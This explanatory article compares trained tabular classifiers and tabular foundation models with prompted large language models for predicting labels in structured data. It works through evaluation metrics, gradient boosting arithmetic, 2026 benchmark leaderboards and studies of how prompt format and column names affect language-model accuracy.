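# Small trained classifiers and prompted large language models on the same structured data

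## The question and how the two kinds of model are scored

Structured data is information laid out as a table, with one row for each case and one column for each recorded fact. Banks, hospitals and shops hold a great deal of it, and many of their decisions depend on predicting one missing value in a new row, such as whether a borrower will repay or a card payment is fraudulent. The long-established method is to fit a small statistical model to past rows. Since the early 2020s, another method has been to describe the new row in words and ask a large language model, a general-purpose text system such as GPT or Claude, to predict the missing value.

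Suppose a lender has a table of 1,000 past loans, 50 of which ended in default, and wants to know how likely a new applicant is to default. The lender can train a small model on the table to learn which combinations of income, debt and payment history went with default, then run the new application through it. Or the lender can leave the table unused, tell a language model that the applicant is 34, earns $41,000 a year and missed one card payment last spring, and ask how likely a default is. Prompting requires no data collection or statistician, and Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, points out that Microsoft Copilot in Excel and Claude for Excel already offer it inside the spreadsheet. Ding frames the choice as one between prompting a language model whose weights stay fixed and collecting data to train a model, and asks how much data training would need.

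Each column used to make the prediction, such as age or income, is a *feature*. The *label* is the answer to be predicted, here "defaulted" or "repaid", and a past row whose label the lender knows is a *labelled example*. A model learns from the labelled examples in the *training set*. The lender then checks it on the *test set*, which is made up of rows held back from training. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) reserves the word "test" for data that play no part in building the model. Rows used to choose between two versions of a model are part of its development, even if the file is called "test".

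A *zero-shot* prompt describes the task and gives the row's features, with no labelled examples. A *few-shot* prompt adds a few labelled examples. Neither changes the language model's weights. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues, 2026), for example, puts three or five labelled rows of each class into the prompt. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) associates zero-shot prompts with an everyday clinician who types a single question, and few-shot prompts with a more advanced clinician who also supplies similar past cases.

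The small models are of several kinds. Logistic regression, the simplest, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results with a constant and converts the sum into a probability, so with 20 numeric features it has 21 numbers to learn (20 weights and a constant). Gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, are more flexible. Both are trained from scratch on every new table. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) contrasts this standard routine with a tabular foundation model, a single network that is pretrained once on a large collection of tasks and then takes the labelled rows of a new table as context. The network is specialised for tables but not for one task, so it can predict both loan defaults and hospital admissions.

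It is also small compared with language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) lists about 7.2 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, for the second version of TabPFN and about 27 million for TabICL, whereas general language models commonly have billions. *TabICLv2* (2026) distinguishes such networks from language models that developers have adapted to tables by writing the rows as text. The practical difference for the lender is that a tabular foundation model needs labelled rows, while a language model can produce an answer from the column names and the new row alone.

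### What makes a comparison fair

Both models should have the same features, since otherwise the result partly measures the effect of the extra columns. Both should also be tested on the same rows, and there should be enough of them. Language models cost money per row, which tempts researchers to test on a sample. Ding, for example, uses at most 100 test rows per table. A hundred of the lender's loans would include about five defaults, so catching one more or one fewer would change the share of defaults caught by 20 percentage points.

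The labels each side uses are hard to count, because a prompt can depend on more labels than it shows. A zero-shot prompt uses none, and a prompt with five randomly drawn examples uses five. But Sanatizadeh and colleagues and Brown and colleagues also tried prompts containing the past rows most similar to the new one, and finding those rows requires searching a pool of labelled examples. Such a prompt shows five or ten labels but depends on having many more. Trying eight prompts and reporting the best one also uses labels, and this is worse because they are the test labels. Ding does this on purpose, to give the language model every advantage, and calls it an "oracle" choice that nobody could make in practice.

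Information about the test rows can also leak into a trained model, for example when the lender uses the whole table to pick the most predictive columns before setting the test rows aside. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, avoid this by estimating quantities such as column averages from the training rows alone. If one borrower has three loans and the lender wants to predict for new borrowers, then by the reasoning of Baygin and colleagues all three loans must be on the same side of the split between training and test rows. No split prevents leakage, however, if a public test table was part of the language model's training text.

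### Scoring one set of predictions

Suppose the lender wants a prediction for all 1,000 loans without ever testing a model on rows that went into fitting it. Five-fold cross-validation does this: divide the table into five blocks of 200 loans, fit the model to four blocks, predict the fifth, and repeat until every block has had its turn. A zero-shot language model needs no fitting and can simply predict all 1,000. Whichever model it is, let it return one of three probabilities of default, with these invented results:

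| Predicted probability of default | Loans | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 6% | 200 | 12 | 188 |
| 1% | 720 | 8 | 712 |

To act on these numbers, the lender needs a threshold above which it rejects a loan. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, derive the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. If a missed default costs the lender nine times as much as rejecting a good borrower, the threshold is 10%. At that threshold, the model flags the 80 loans in the top group. It catches 30 defaults, misses 20, wrongly flags 50 good loans and correctly passes 900.

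*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are correct, which here is (30 + 900) / 1,000, or 93%. A rule that always predicts "no default" scores higher, at 95%, because it correctly predicts all 950 repaid loans, but it identifies no defaults. A lender who judged by accuracy alone would still choose the rule over the model.

*Precision* is the share of flagged loans that defaulted, 30 / 80 or 37.5%. *Recall* is the share of defaults that the model flagged, 30 / 50 or 60%. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. At 5% the model flags 280 loans and catches 42 defaults, so recall rises to 84% while precision falls to 15%. Accuracy also drops, to 75.4%. But for a lender who loses 19 times as much on a missed default as on a lost customer, the lower threshold is better, because its errors cost 8 × 19 + 238 = 390 units, against 20 × 19 + 50 = 430 at the 10% threshold.

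The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. At the 10% threshold, it is 0.462 for defaults and 0.963 for repaid loans. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the two, 0.712. Each class counts equally, however rare, so the rule that always predicts "no default" gets only 0.487. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, show that some researchers use the same name for a different formula, averaging precision and recall over the classes before taking the harmonic mean, and that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites several papers that use this alternative. The difference is small here, since the alternative gives 0.722, but macro-F1 figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same formula.

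Unlike all of these measures, *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting one half. The loan table has 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one defaulted and one repaid loan. The model scores the defaulted loan higher in 35,544 pairs and gives both loans the same score in 9,452, so its AUROC is 0.848. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering.

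AUROC depends partly on whether a model returns a probability or only a class. If the same model had returned only "flag" or "pass", the number of tied pairs would roughly double, to 19,500, and its AUROC would fall to 0.774, although its underlying predictions were no worse. Ding lists this among the limitations of a design in which the language models gave a class and no probability. AUROC is also less certain on small test sets. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the standard error on 0.848 is about 0.03 with all 1,000 loans and about 0.11 with a hundred loans and five defaults. On a test that small, a gap of 0.05 between two models could easily be due to chance.

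*PR-AUC*, the area under the curve of precision against recall, summarises how precise the model remains as the threshold falls and recall grows. A common way to compute it is average precision, which weights the precision at each step by the recall gained there: 0.60 × 0.375 + 0.24 × 0.15 + 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.269. A random ordering scores about the base rate (the share of positive cases), which is 0.05 here, rather than 0.5. Baesens and colleagues therefore also report an adjusted version, in which a random ordering scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For these loans it is 0.23.

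Researchers often recommend PR-AUC over AUROC when positive cases are rare, but this advice is disputed. Van Calster and colleagues object that PR-AUC does not directly count correctly passed cases and that it changes with the base rate. In the loan example, if there were equal numbers of defaulted and repaid loans and the spread of scores within each group stayed the same, PR-AUC would rise from 0.27 to 0.82, while AUROC would stay at 0.848. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that correcting a wrongly ordered pair of neighbours in the ranking adds the same amount to AUROC wherever the pair sits, but adds more to PR-AUC near the top. PR-AUC therefore suits a fraud team that can check only the 80 most suspicious payments each day. It suits the lender less well, because the expensive errors are defaults with low scores. On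 this analysis, the choice of measure depends on what the predictions are for, and the rarity of positive cases is not enough reason to prefer PR-AUC.

Neither area measures whether the probabilities are right. Dividing every prediction by ten leaves the order of the loans unchanged, so AUROC and PR-AUC stay the same, but no loan reaches the 10% threshold any more. The *Brier score* does measure this kind of error. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan, so lower is better. A defaulted loan in the top group contributes (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 and a repaid one contributes (0 − 0.4)² = 0.16. The average over all 1,000 loans is 0.038, and it rises to 0.048 after the division by ten.

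Baesens and colleagues call the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that predicting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. They add that it combines calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, with how well the model separates the cases. Predicting the base rate of 5% for every loan gives a Brier score of 0.0475, so when an outcome is rare, a score close to zero doesn't show that a model is good unless it is compared with this baseline.

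| Measure | The model, 10% threshold where needed | Always "no default", at probability 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| Precision | 37.5% | undefined |
| Recall | 60.0% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.712 | 0.487 |
| AUROC | 0.848 | 0.500 |
| PR-AUC | 0.269 | 0.050 |
| Brier score | 0.038 | 0.050 |

### What the answer turns on

Whether the lender should train or prompt depends first on the number of labels. Without any, it cannot train a classifier. With 1,000 loans, it has 50 defaults to learn from, while a newer lender with 100 loans would have about five. The number of columns also matters. The 14 loan-default tables that Baesens and colleagues assembled have between 8 and 2,986 features. Extra columns can carry useful information, but they also give a trained model more to estimate from the same few defaults, and they lengthen every prompt.

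A language model can relate a column called "Months since last missed payment" to the large amount of text written about credit, and it might do the same with a loan officer's free-text note. It can't do this with a column called V17, although a trained model can use the values in that column just as well as if it had a descriptive name. Rare outcomes affect both approaches. At a 5% default rate, five labelled examples drawn at random will include no default about 77% of the time, so a few-shot prompt may well show the language model only loans that didn't default.

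The last condition is the volume of predictions. A lender with ten applications a week can use a slow and relatively expensive model, but a card network scoring millions of payments a day cannot. High volume does not always favour the specialised model, however. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that a tabular foundation model needs no training on the new table but processes the labelled rows as context at prediction time, so the computation it requires also grows with use.

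## How specialised tabular models learn from a table

Logistic regression, boosted trees and tabular foundation models all start from the same labelled rows but use them in very different ways. For features x₁ to xₖ, the formula of logistic regression is:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The score z is the logarithm of the odds of default, p / (1 − p). If the weight on missed payments is 0.7, each missed payment adds 0.7 to the score, which roughly doubles the odds. Fitting the model means finding the constant and weights that minimise the *log loss*, a penalty of −ln(p) for each defaulted loan and −ln(1 − p) for each repaid one, averaged over the table. A tenth missed payment adds as much to the score as the first, and a low income has the same effect on the score whatever the payment history, unless the analyst adds columns by hand that let these effects vary.

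### Gradient boosting in two rounds

Gradient boosting can pick up these patterns without that help. It builds the score z from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that remain after the trees before it. Six invented loans are enough to follow the arithmetic:

| Loan | Missed payments | Income ($000) | Outcome | Error at start | Probability after tree 1 | Error after tree 1 | Probability after tree 2 |
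|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | repaid | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.32 |
| B | 0 | 40 | repaid | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.32 |
| C | 1 | 75 | repaid | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.32 |
| D | 0 | 24 | defaulted | +0.50 | 0.38 | +0.62 | 0.70 |
| E | 2 | 38 | defaulted | +0.50 | 0.73 | +0.27 | 0.67 |
| F | 3 | 62 | defaulted | +0.50 | 0.73 | +0.27 | 0.67 |

Jayawardhana, Tu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* that the starting point is usually the same constant for every row. Half of these loans defaulted, so the constant is a probability of 50%, or z = 0.

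The algorithm then works out how each score should move. The gradient of the log loss with respect to z is p − y, where y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. The loss therefore falls fastest if each score moves in proportion to y − p, the prediction error. At the start, this error is +0.5 for every default and −0.5 for every repaid loan.

To correct scores for new applicants, whose errors aren't known yet, the algorithm fits a small tree that predicts each loan's error from its features. Each tree here has one split. To choose it, the algorithm tries every threshold in every column and keeps the one that leaves the errors within each group most alike. Splitting at "two or more missed payments" reduces the sum of squared differences between the errors and their group averages from 1.5 to 0.75, and no other split gets it below 1.2.

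The algorithm now calculates a correction to each group's score. A common formula divides the sum of the group's errors by its sum of p(1 − p). This gives 1 / 0.5 = +2 for loans E and F and −1 / 1 = −1 for the other four. The algorithm applies only a fraction of each correction, a precaution called *shrinkage*. The fraction is one half here, but is usually 0.1 or less. The scores become +1 and −0.5, which correspond to probabilities of 73% and 38%.

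In the second round, loan D has the largest error, since it defaulted without any missed payments. The best split is now "income below $27,000", which separates D from the rest. After shrinkage, the tree adds 1.32 to D's score and subtracts 0.27 from each of the others. The average log loss, which fell from 0.693 to 0.504 in the first round, falls to 0.382. The predictions for loans E and F get slightly worse because they share a group with three repaid loans, and a third tree would start from that error.

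For a new applicant with an income of $20,000 and two missed payments, the score is 0 + 1 + 1.32 = 2.32, a probability of 91%. None of the six loans had both warning signs, but the model can still score the combination by adding the contributions from each tree. Trees with more than one split can also represent interactions, for example by applying an income threshold only to borrowers who have missed payments.

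The second tree's output for low incomes was based on a single loan, which may well have been a fluke. Developers guard against this by setting a minimum number of rows per group, which they have to lower when the table has only a few rows. They also stop adding trees once the error on rows held back from training stops falling.

### Why trees suit tables

A tree's split depends only on the order of a column's values, so recording income in cents or taking its logarithm changes the threshold but leaves the same loans on each side. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research paper, gives this as one reason trees succeed, along with their tolerance of uninformative columns, mixed column types and missing entries. A column of random application numbers rarely offers the best split, so trees seldom use it. A tree can capture a sudden jump in risk at the second missed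 payment with one split, while logistic regression would have to approximate it with a slope. If some incomes are blank, XGBoost tries the blank rows on each side of a split and keeps the better choice, so it can also learn that people who leave the field empty default more often.

According to Jayawardhana and colleagues, one drawback of boosted trees is that they use the values in a table but not the column headers. A person might guess that weight matters for heart disease before seeing any patients, but a boosted model has to learn this from the data.

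The fitted model is small. A tree with 31 leaves has 30 splits, each with a column and a threshold, and 31 output values, which makes 91 numbers. A hundred such trees hold about 9,100.

### Tabular foundation models

Most of a tabular foundation model's training happens before it is given the lender's table. Developers typically generate large numbers of artificial tables and train a network to fill in their missing labels. *Seldon TFM family* (Angebault, Atienza and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Neuralk-AI, describes the usual generator, a *structural causal model*. It draws a random, loop-free graph of causes and effects, and computes each node's value as a random function of the nodes that feed into it. Some nodes become features and one becomes the label. The generator varies the number of rows and columns, the share of categories and the functions. Seldon's generator also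 blanks out cells in half of the tables.

The developers train the network on one artificial table after another. For each table, they keep the labels on some rows, hide them on the rest, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the log loss on its predictions of the hidden labels. The network learns a general procedure for using labelled rows to predict the labels of other rows, and its weights stay fixed after training.

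The lender gives the network all 1,000 past loans with their outcomes, together with the new application. Kong and colleagues' TabFM first compares each value with the others in its column, to establish whether an income of $24,000, for example, is low for this table. It then combines the features of each row into a list of 1,024 numbers. In the last and by far the largest stage, it compares the new application's list with those of the labelled loans and their outcomes, and returns a probability. New applications cannot influence one another, because this stage compares each row only with the labelled ones. The whole process takes a single forward pass, which is one run through the network with no change to its weights, although many developers average several passes with the columns in different orders.

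Practice on invented tables is thought to help with real loans because the network approximates Bayesian prediction. Suppose there were only two possible worlds, equally likely at first. In world A, half of all borrowers with missed payments default. In world B, missed payments are irrelevant and 10% of borrowers default. The lender has seen two borrowers with missed payments, one of whom defaulted. The probability of this record is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in world A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in world B, so the probability of world A rises to 0.25 / 0.34, or 74%. The forecast for the next such borrower is the weighted average, 0.74 × 50% + 0.26 × 10%, or about 39%.

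A tabular foundation model needs the same average over every process φ that its generator could have produced. Given the labelled rows D and a new row x*, the ideal prediction is

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Here p(φ | D) is the probability of each process after seeing the labelled rows. Nobody can compute this integral for a realistic range of processes. But log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so a network trained on tables from the generator gets its best expected score by returning exactly the probability the integral defines. Training therefore pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer.

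The answer is Bayesian only relative to the *prior*, the distribution of tables that the generator produces. Angebault and colleagues write that such a network works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those from the prior. They also built artificial tables to find weak spots. In one, the label depends on whether the number of "yes" values among eight yes-or-no features is odd or even, with 5% of the labels flipped. The best possible accuracy was 95.4%, and both Seldon models reached it. Kumo-Tabular, one of the strongest networks on public leaderboards, got 67.4%, and several others were close to chance. Neuralk chose these tests and sells a competing model, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the failures show that a network with a high average rank can still miss some patterns entirely.

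The networks have grown quickly. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026), the September report from Prior Labs, lists 7 million parameters for the second TabPFN's classifier, 53 million for TabPFN-3's classifier and 220 million for TabPFN-3.5, which handles both classification and regression. TabFM has 409 million. Kumo-Tabular is about the size of the larger open Seldon model, which has 213 million. The figures conflict for LimiX-2, from Stable AI and Tsinghua University. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported 400 million at its launch (*中国团队发布LimiX-2，结构化数据基础模型登顶国际榜单*, 2026), while the developers' paper, *LimiX-2* (2026), describes it as four times smaller than TabFM.

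### The leaderboards in late 2026

TabArena is a benchmark with a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. It has 51 tables, 38 for classification and 13 for predicting a number, each with 9 to 30 train-test splits. It ranks models by Elo, the chess rating system, treating each split as a game between two models. A random forest (an average of many separately grown trees) with default settings has a fixed rating of 1000, and a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about ten games out of eleven.

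In 2025, *TabArena* still described boosted trees as strong contenders and found that foundation models excelled on smaller datasets. The table below shows how much the ratings have changed in 2026. The June figures come from a copy of the official board in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, the September figures from tests by Jäger and colleagues, and the November figures from the official board as Angebault and colleagues report it. "Tuned" means the developers searched many settings and combined the best.

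| Model | 10 June 2026 | 14 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2-1016 | – | – | 1998 |
| Kumo-Tabular | – | – | 1971 |
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | – | 1910 | – |
| Seldon | – | – | 1904 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | – | 1866 | – |
| TabFM | – | 1780 | – |
| TabPFN-3 | 1673 | 1631 | – |
| TabICLv2 | 1596 | 1565 | – |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1433 | 1404 | – |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1417 | 1394 | – |
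| XGBoost, tuned | 1375 | 1352 | – |
| Linear or logistic regression, tuned | 962 | – | – |

Ratings from different dates are not strictly comparable. TabPFN-3 lost 42 points over the summer although the model had not changed, most likely because stronger opponents had joined.

The ranking of the top models also depends on who runs the test. In May, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that a slower "Thinking" version of TabPFN-3 led every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 points. In September, Jäger and colleagues ranked TabPFN-3.5-Thinking first, Kong and colleagues put three versions of TabFM at the top, and *LimiX-2* reported that LimiX-2 won with a score of 1963. On the official leaderboard of 16 November, LimiX-2-1016 and Kumo-Tabular, a model from NVIDIA, held the top two places for classification. Seldon was fourth overall, with an uncertainty interval that overlapped those of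 the three entries above it. In an undated test, AIMultiple timed Mitra-v2, another recent foundation model, at 1.5 seconds per fold, against 7.6 for Kumo-Tabular.

The leading foundation models' advantage over boosted trees is much better established than their ranking among themselves. But Elo ratings measure how often a model wins, not by how much. In September, TabPFN-3.5 was 462 points ahead of tuned LightGBM, which implies it would win about 93% of the time. Jäger and colleagues also report that using the best model for each table would reduce error by an average of 7.0% compared with TabPFN-3.5 and 16.4% compared with LightGBM. A lender who switched from trees to a foundation model could therefore expect better predictions on most tables, but often only modestly better.

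TabArena's tables have at most 100,000 training rows and mostly resemble the simple case in which training and test rows come from the same population. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested harder conditions in *Beyond IID*, published in June. In some of their tests, models had to predict later rows from earlier ones, or cases from a hospital or country absent from the training rows. Even the best foundation models fell behind tuned conventional models in these tests, and on tables with many rows, many columns, text, or categories with many values.

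TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed the gap. Jäger and colleagues found that it ranked first overall on the same benchmark, but tuned conventional neural networks still did better on large tables and on tables with grouped or time-ordered splits. When the researchers excluded tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best older methods on tables with grouped or time-ordered splits.

Biomedical data provide another test of how far the leaderboard results apply elsewhere. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, November 2026) compared 23 models, 21 of which could handle every type of task, on 94 public datasets. These ranged from hospital records to gene activity, and some had nearly 40,000 features. The five best models included at least one foundation model on 88 datasets, at least one tree-based model on 57, at least one neural network trained from scratch on 48,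 and at least one simpler method, such as a linear model, on 41.

Individual models were much closer together. TabICLv2 had the best average rank, 8.0 out of 21, but TabM, a neural network trained from scratch, had 8.2 and CatBoost had 9.1. Of the ten best-ranked models, five were foundation models, two were neural networks trained from scratch and three were tree-based. No two of these ten differed significantly. The study did not include TabPFN-3.5, TabFM or LimiX-2, so it probably understates how well the best foundation models could do by the time it appeared.

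Several foundation models also failed to finish on some of the larger tables, usually for lack of memory or time. They were slow on the tables they did finish. TabICLv2 took a median of 24 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, against 0.02 seconds for LightGBM. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found that tuned LightGBM, CatBoost and TabM offered the best trade-offs when prediction time was limited. When they took training and tuning into account, default settings became more attractive, and untuned LightGBM was among the best choices.

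## How a prompted language model classifies a row

A language model takes text as its input, so the lender first has to write the new application out in words. Researchers call this step *serialisation*. With a question added at the end, the application might become:

> The age is 34. The yearly income is 41,000 dollars. The number of missed card payments is 1. Will this person default on the loan? Yes or no? Answer:

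The model splits this text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. "Yes" and "No" are two candidates among many thousands. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Nothing in the procedure is specific to tables or loans, and the model's weights stay the same.

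Two papers from 2022 established the approach, although both also fine-tuned their models, changing the weights by further training on labelled rows from each table. *LIFT* (Dinh, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) wrote rows as sentences and fine-tuned GPT-J and GPT-3 on them. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) did the same with T0, an open model with 11 billion parameters, but also tested it without any labelled rows. Prompting alone was weak at the time. In *LIFT*, GPT-3 with between 14 and 50 labelled rows in its prompt did better than always predicting the most common class on only three of six tables.

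### Writing the prompt

Hegselmann and colleagues compared several ways of writing a row, including a list ("age: 34"), one short sentence per feature, and prose written by a second language model. When T0 had no labelled examples, sentences worked better than lists, but fine-tuning on eight examples removed the difference. The model-written prose did worse overall, perhaps because the second model sometimes left out features or invented facts. For example, when the task was to rate cars, GPT-3 added to some rows that the car was a good choice.

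The 2024 survey *Large Language Models(LLMs) on Tabular Data* cites evidence that GPT models answer questions about whole tables better when the table is in HTML or XML. Later comparisons suggest that format matters little for classifying rows. In *TabICLv2*, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 did no better with the sentence format than with a more compact one. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) tested five formats on 32 tables and found that the choice of format mattered less than whether the prompt explained the task.

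The lender can therefore use whichever clear format is shortest. Length matters because even three columns and two labelled examples can take more than 100 tokens, as Kang, Ram and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification*. Replacing codes with words is also worthwhile. Hegselmann and colleagues, for example, changed the column name "hours_per_week" to "work hours per week" and the value "private" to "private sector employee".

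The task description can be a single question, as in the loan prompt, or can define the label and describe the population. A lender might explain that "default" means 90 days without a payment and that all applicants are existing customers. In a few-shot prompt, the labelled examples come before the new row, in the same format but with the answers filled in.

A lender could also add its own lending rules to the prompt. Grushina and colleagues tested this on 24 artificial tables, using a language model to generate both the tables and the rules for labeling them. Five language models reached AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.65 when given the rules without a task description, and 0.73 to 0.86 when given both. Rules such as "income below 27,000 means class 1" are of little use if the prompt doesn't explain what class 1 is. The gain could well be smaller in practice, because the same model generated the rules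 and the data, and a real lender's rules would fit its loans less closely.

### Reading a score from the answer

There are four common ways to turn the model's output into a score. For the applicant above, they might give these invented results:

| Method | Output | Score for default |
|---|---|---|
| Generated label | "No" | 0 |
| Stated probability | "15%" | 0.15 |
| Probability of the label token | "Yes" 0.12, "No" 0.48, other tokens 0.40 | 0.20 |
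| Share of repeated draws | "Yes" in 5 of 20 answers | 0.25 |

The generated label is the simplest output, and any chatbot can provide it. But it puts every applicant into one of two groups, so the lender cannot rank applicants within a group or move its threshold. Software also has to match the text to one of the permitted labels. Dinh and colleagues counted an answer that matched no label as an error, which happened in about 1% of cases or fewer.

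To get a stated probability, the lender asks for a number instead of a label. In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) used such a prompt to check decision trees they had built from a language model's suggestions. The prompt described the path to one leaf of the tree and asked for a confidence score for each possible label. If the highest score exceeded 0.7 and belonged to a label other than the leaf's current prediction, the researchers changed the prediction. The model generates a stated probability such as "15%" token by token, like any other text, so the number need not match the probability the model gives to the word "Yes".

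The third method uses that probability directly. In the example, "Yes" has a probability of 0.12, and "Yes" and "No" together have 0.60, so the score for "Yes" is 0.12 / 0.60, or 20%. The remaining 0.40 belongs to tokens that could start a different kind of reply, such as "The" or "Based". Hegselmann and colleagues scored T0 this way. If a label is several tokens long, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. A *decision model* is a language model trained to return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers, so its normal output is this kind of score.

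Grushina and colleagues compared label-token probabilities with generated answers on 32 real tables. Without labelled examples, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged an AUROC of 0.70 with token probabilities and 0.71 with generated answers. Token probabilities did much worse with the 1.7-billion-parameter version, averaging 0.53 against 0.62 for generated answers. Computing token probabilities was about 4.5 times faster than generating answers because the model didn't have to write anything, but only 1.4 times faster when the prompt contained 64 examples, since most of the computation then went into processing the prompt. The method also requires access to token probabilities, and the researchers had to leave GPT-4o-mini out of this comparison because OpenAI's interface did not provide the ones they needed.

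The last method needs no such access, since the lender asks the same question many times and counts the "Yes" replies. The *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks among the likely tokens, must be above zero. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each token as often as the model's probabilities imply. If the model answers immediately and the lender discards replies that are neither "Yes" nor "No", the share of "Yes" is a noisy estimate of the 20% from the third method. With 20 valid draws, its standard error is about 9 percentage points, so 5 "Yes" replies in 20 would be unremarkable. Repeated draws are more useful when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the final token's probability then depends on the one line of reasoning before it, and repeated draws average over many.

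Dinh and colleagues tested repeated draws on tables where the label was a number. They drew 20 predictions per row from a GPT-J model fine-tuned on 1,000 rows from each table, and the spread of these predictions nearly matched the random noise in the training data. Because the model was fine-tuned, this result does not show that a prompted model's draws would vary by the right amount.

### Knowing what the columns mean

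A good prediction can draw on two kinds of information. The first is what the model learned about credit in training, which helps only if the model can interpret the columns and values. In a zero-shot prompt, this is all the model has. The second is any labelled rows in the prompt, which can show patterns specific to this lender.

A study of prototype cars seems to show that a prompted model can fail when it can't recognise the values. In *LLMs on Tabular Data with Limited Semantics*, Vila Pons, Tzachristas and Antoniou (2026) worked with BMW to predict which newly registered prototypes would later need a retrofit (a change to their hardware or software). The table had 284,271 vehicles, of which 4.4% needed one. All the categorical values were *hashed* for confidentiality, so an engine type, for example, appeared as a meaningless code. Claude Sonnet 4 received each row as text, along with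 a few labelled examples, and its AUROC was 0.500, no better than chance. CatBoost, trained on the same kind of data, reached 0.997.

Claude was probably giving the same answer for every car. The confidence interval around its AUROC ran from 0.500 to 0.500, whereas random guessing on a few hundred rows would have produced some spread. Its F1 score of 0.086 is also what giving every car the same score would produce if 9 of 200 test cars needed a retrofit. In a second task, with 15 types of retrofit to choose from, Claude had an accuracy of 10%, a weighted F1 of 0.018 and a macro-F1 of 0.012. A model that always named the same type, and was right for a tenth of the visits, would get the same three figures.

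The hashed values still carried information. Vila Pons and colleagues used another language model, Amazon's Titan, to convert each row's text into a list of 1,024 numbers. A logistic regression they trained on 5,000 of these lists reached an AUROC of 0.982. With thousands of labeled rows, a trained classifier can learn which codes go with retrofits, but a handful of examples in a prompt can cover only a few of the codes.

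This study is weaker evidence about meaning than it first appears, because it did not test the same prompt on the original values. A badly worded prompt or an error in reading the answers could also produce a constant result. The study tested Claude on only 200 to 500 rows per task, but the sample size hardly matters when the failure is this complete.

Qiu and colleagues gave four language models the rows of six fairly recent tables, first with a task description and the real names of columns and labels, and then with names such as "Feature 2" and "Class 0". The prompts included no labelled examples. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and the average drop across all 24 was 20 percentage points. On a table of brain tumours, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 89% to 34%. On one about rice farming, where its accuracy was only 34.5% with the real names, it fell to 31.5%.

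However, some of this loss comes from hiding the label names. The tumour table has two classes, so a model with 34% accuracy would have scored 66% with its answers swapped. DeepSeek-V3 may have sorted the patients into roughly the right groups with nothing to indicate which group was "Class 0". The 20 points therefore measure the value of all the names and the description together.

Grushina and colleagues measured some of these effects separately on 24 well-known tables. They started with a zero-shot prompt that used placeholder column names and a neutral instruction. Adding the real column names raised average AUROC from 0.63 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.60 to 0.68 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. Adding a task description then raised it by another 0.03 to 0.06 for the four larger models they tested, but slightly lowered it for the smallest. With 64 labelled examples in the prompt,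 the names and description together added about 0.03 or less.

These AUROCs are probably too high, because whenever a model scored below 0.5 on a table, the researchers replaced its score with one minus that score. This is equivalent to reversing the model's answers, which a user without labels could not know to do. The adjustment probably helps the worst prompts most, so meaningful names may help more than these figures suggest.

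Hegselmann and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned T0. Removing the column names, or attaching them to the wrong values, hurt the model's performance when it had few labelled examples but made little difference once it had hundreds. Consistently swapping the values within each column, for example replacing every "Master" with "Preschool", hurt performance even more. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) questions part of this evidence. The version without column names also lacked the surrounding template, so the model lost the row's layout too. A fairer test would keep the layout and replace each name with an identifier such as "feature_001".

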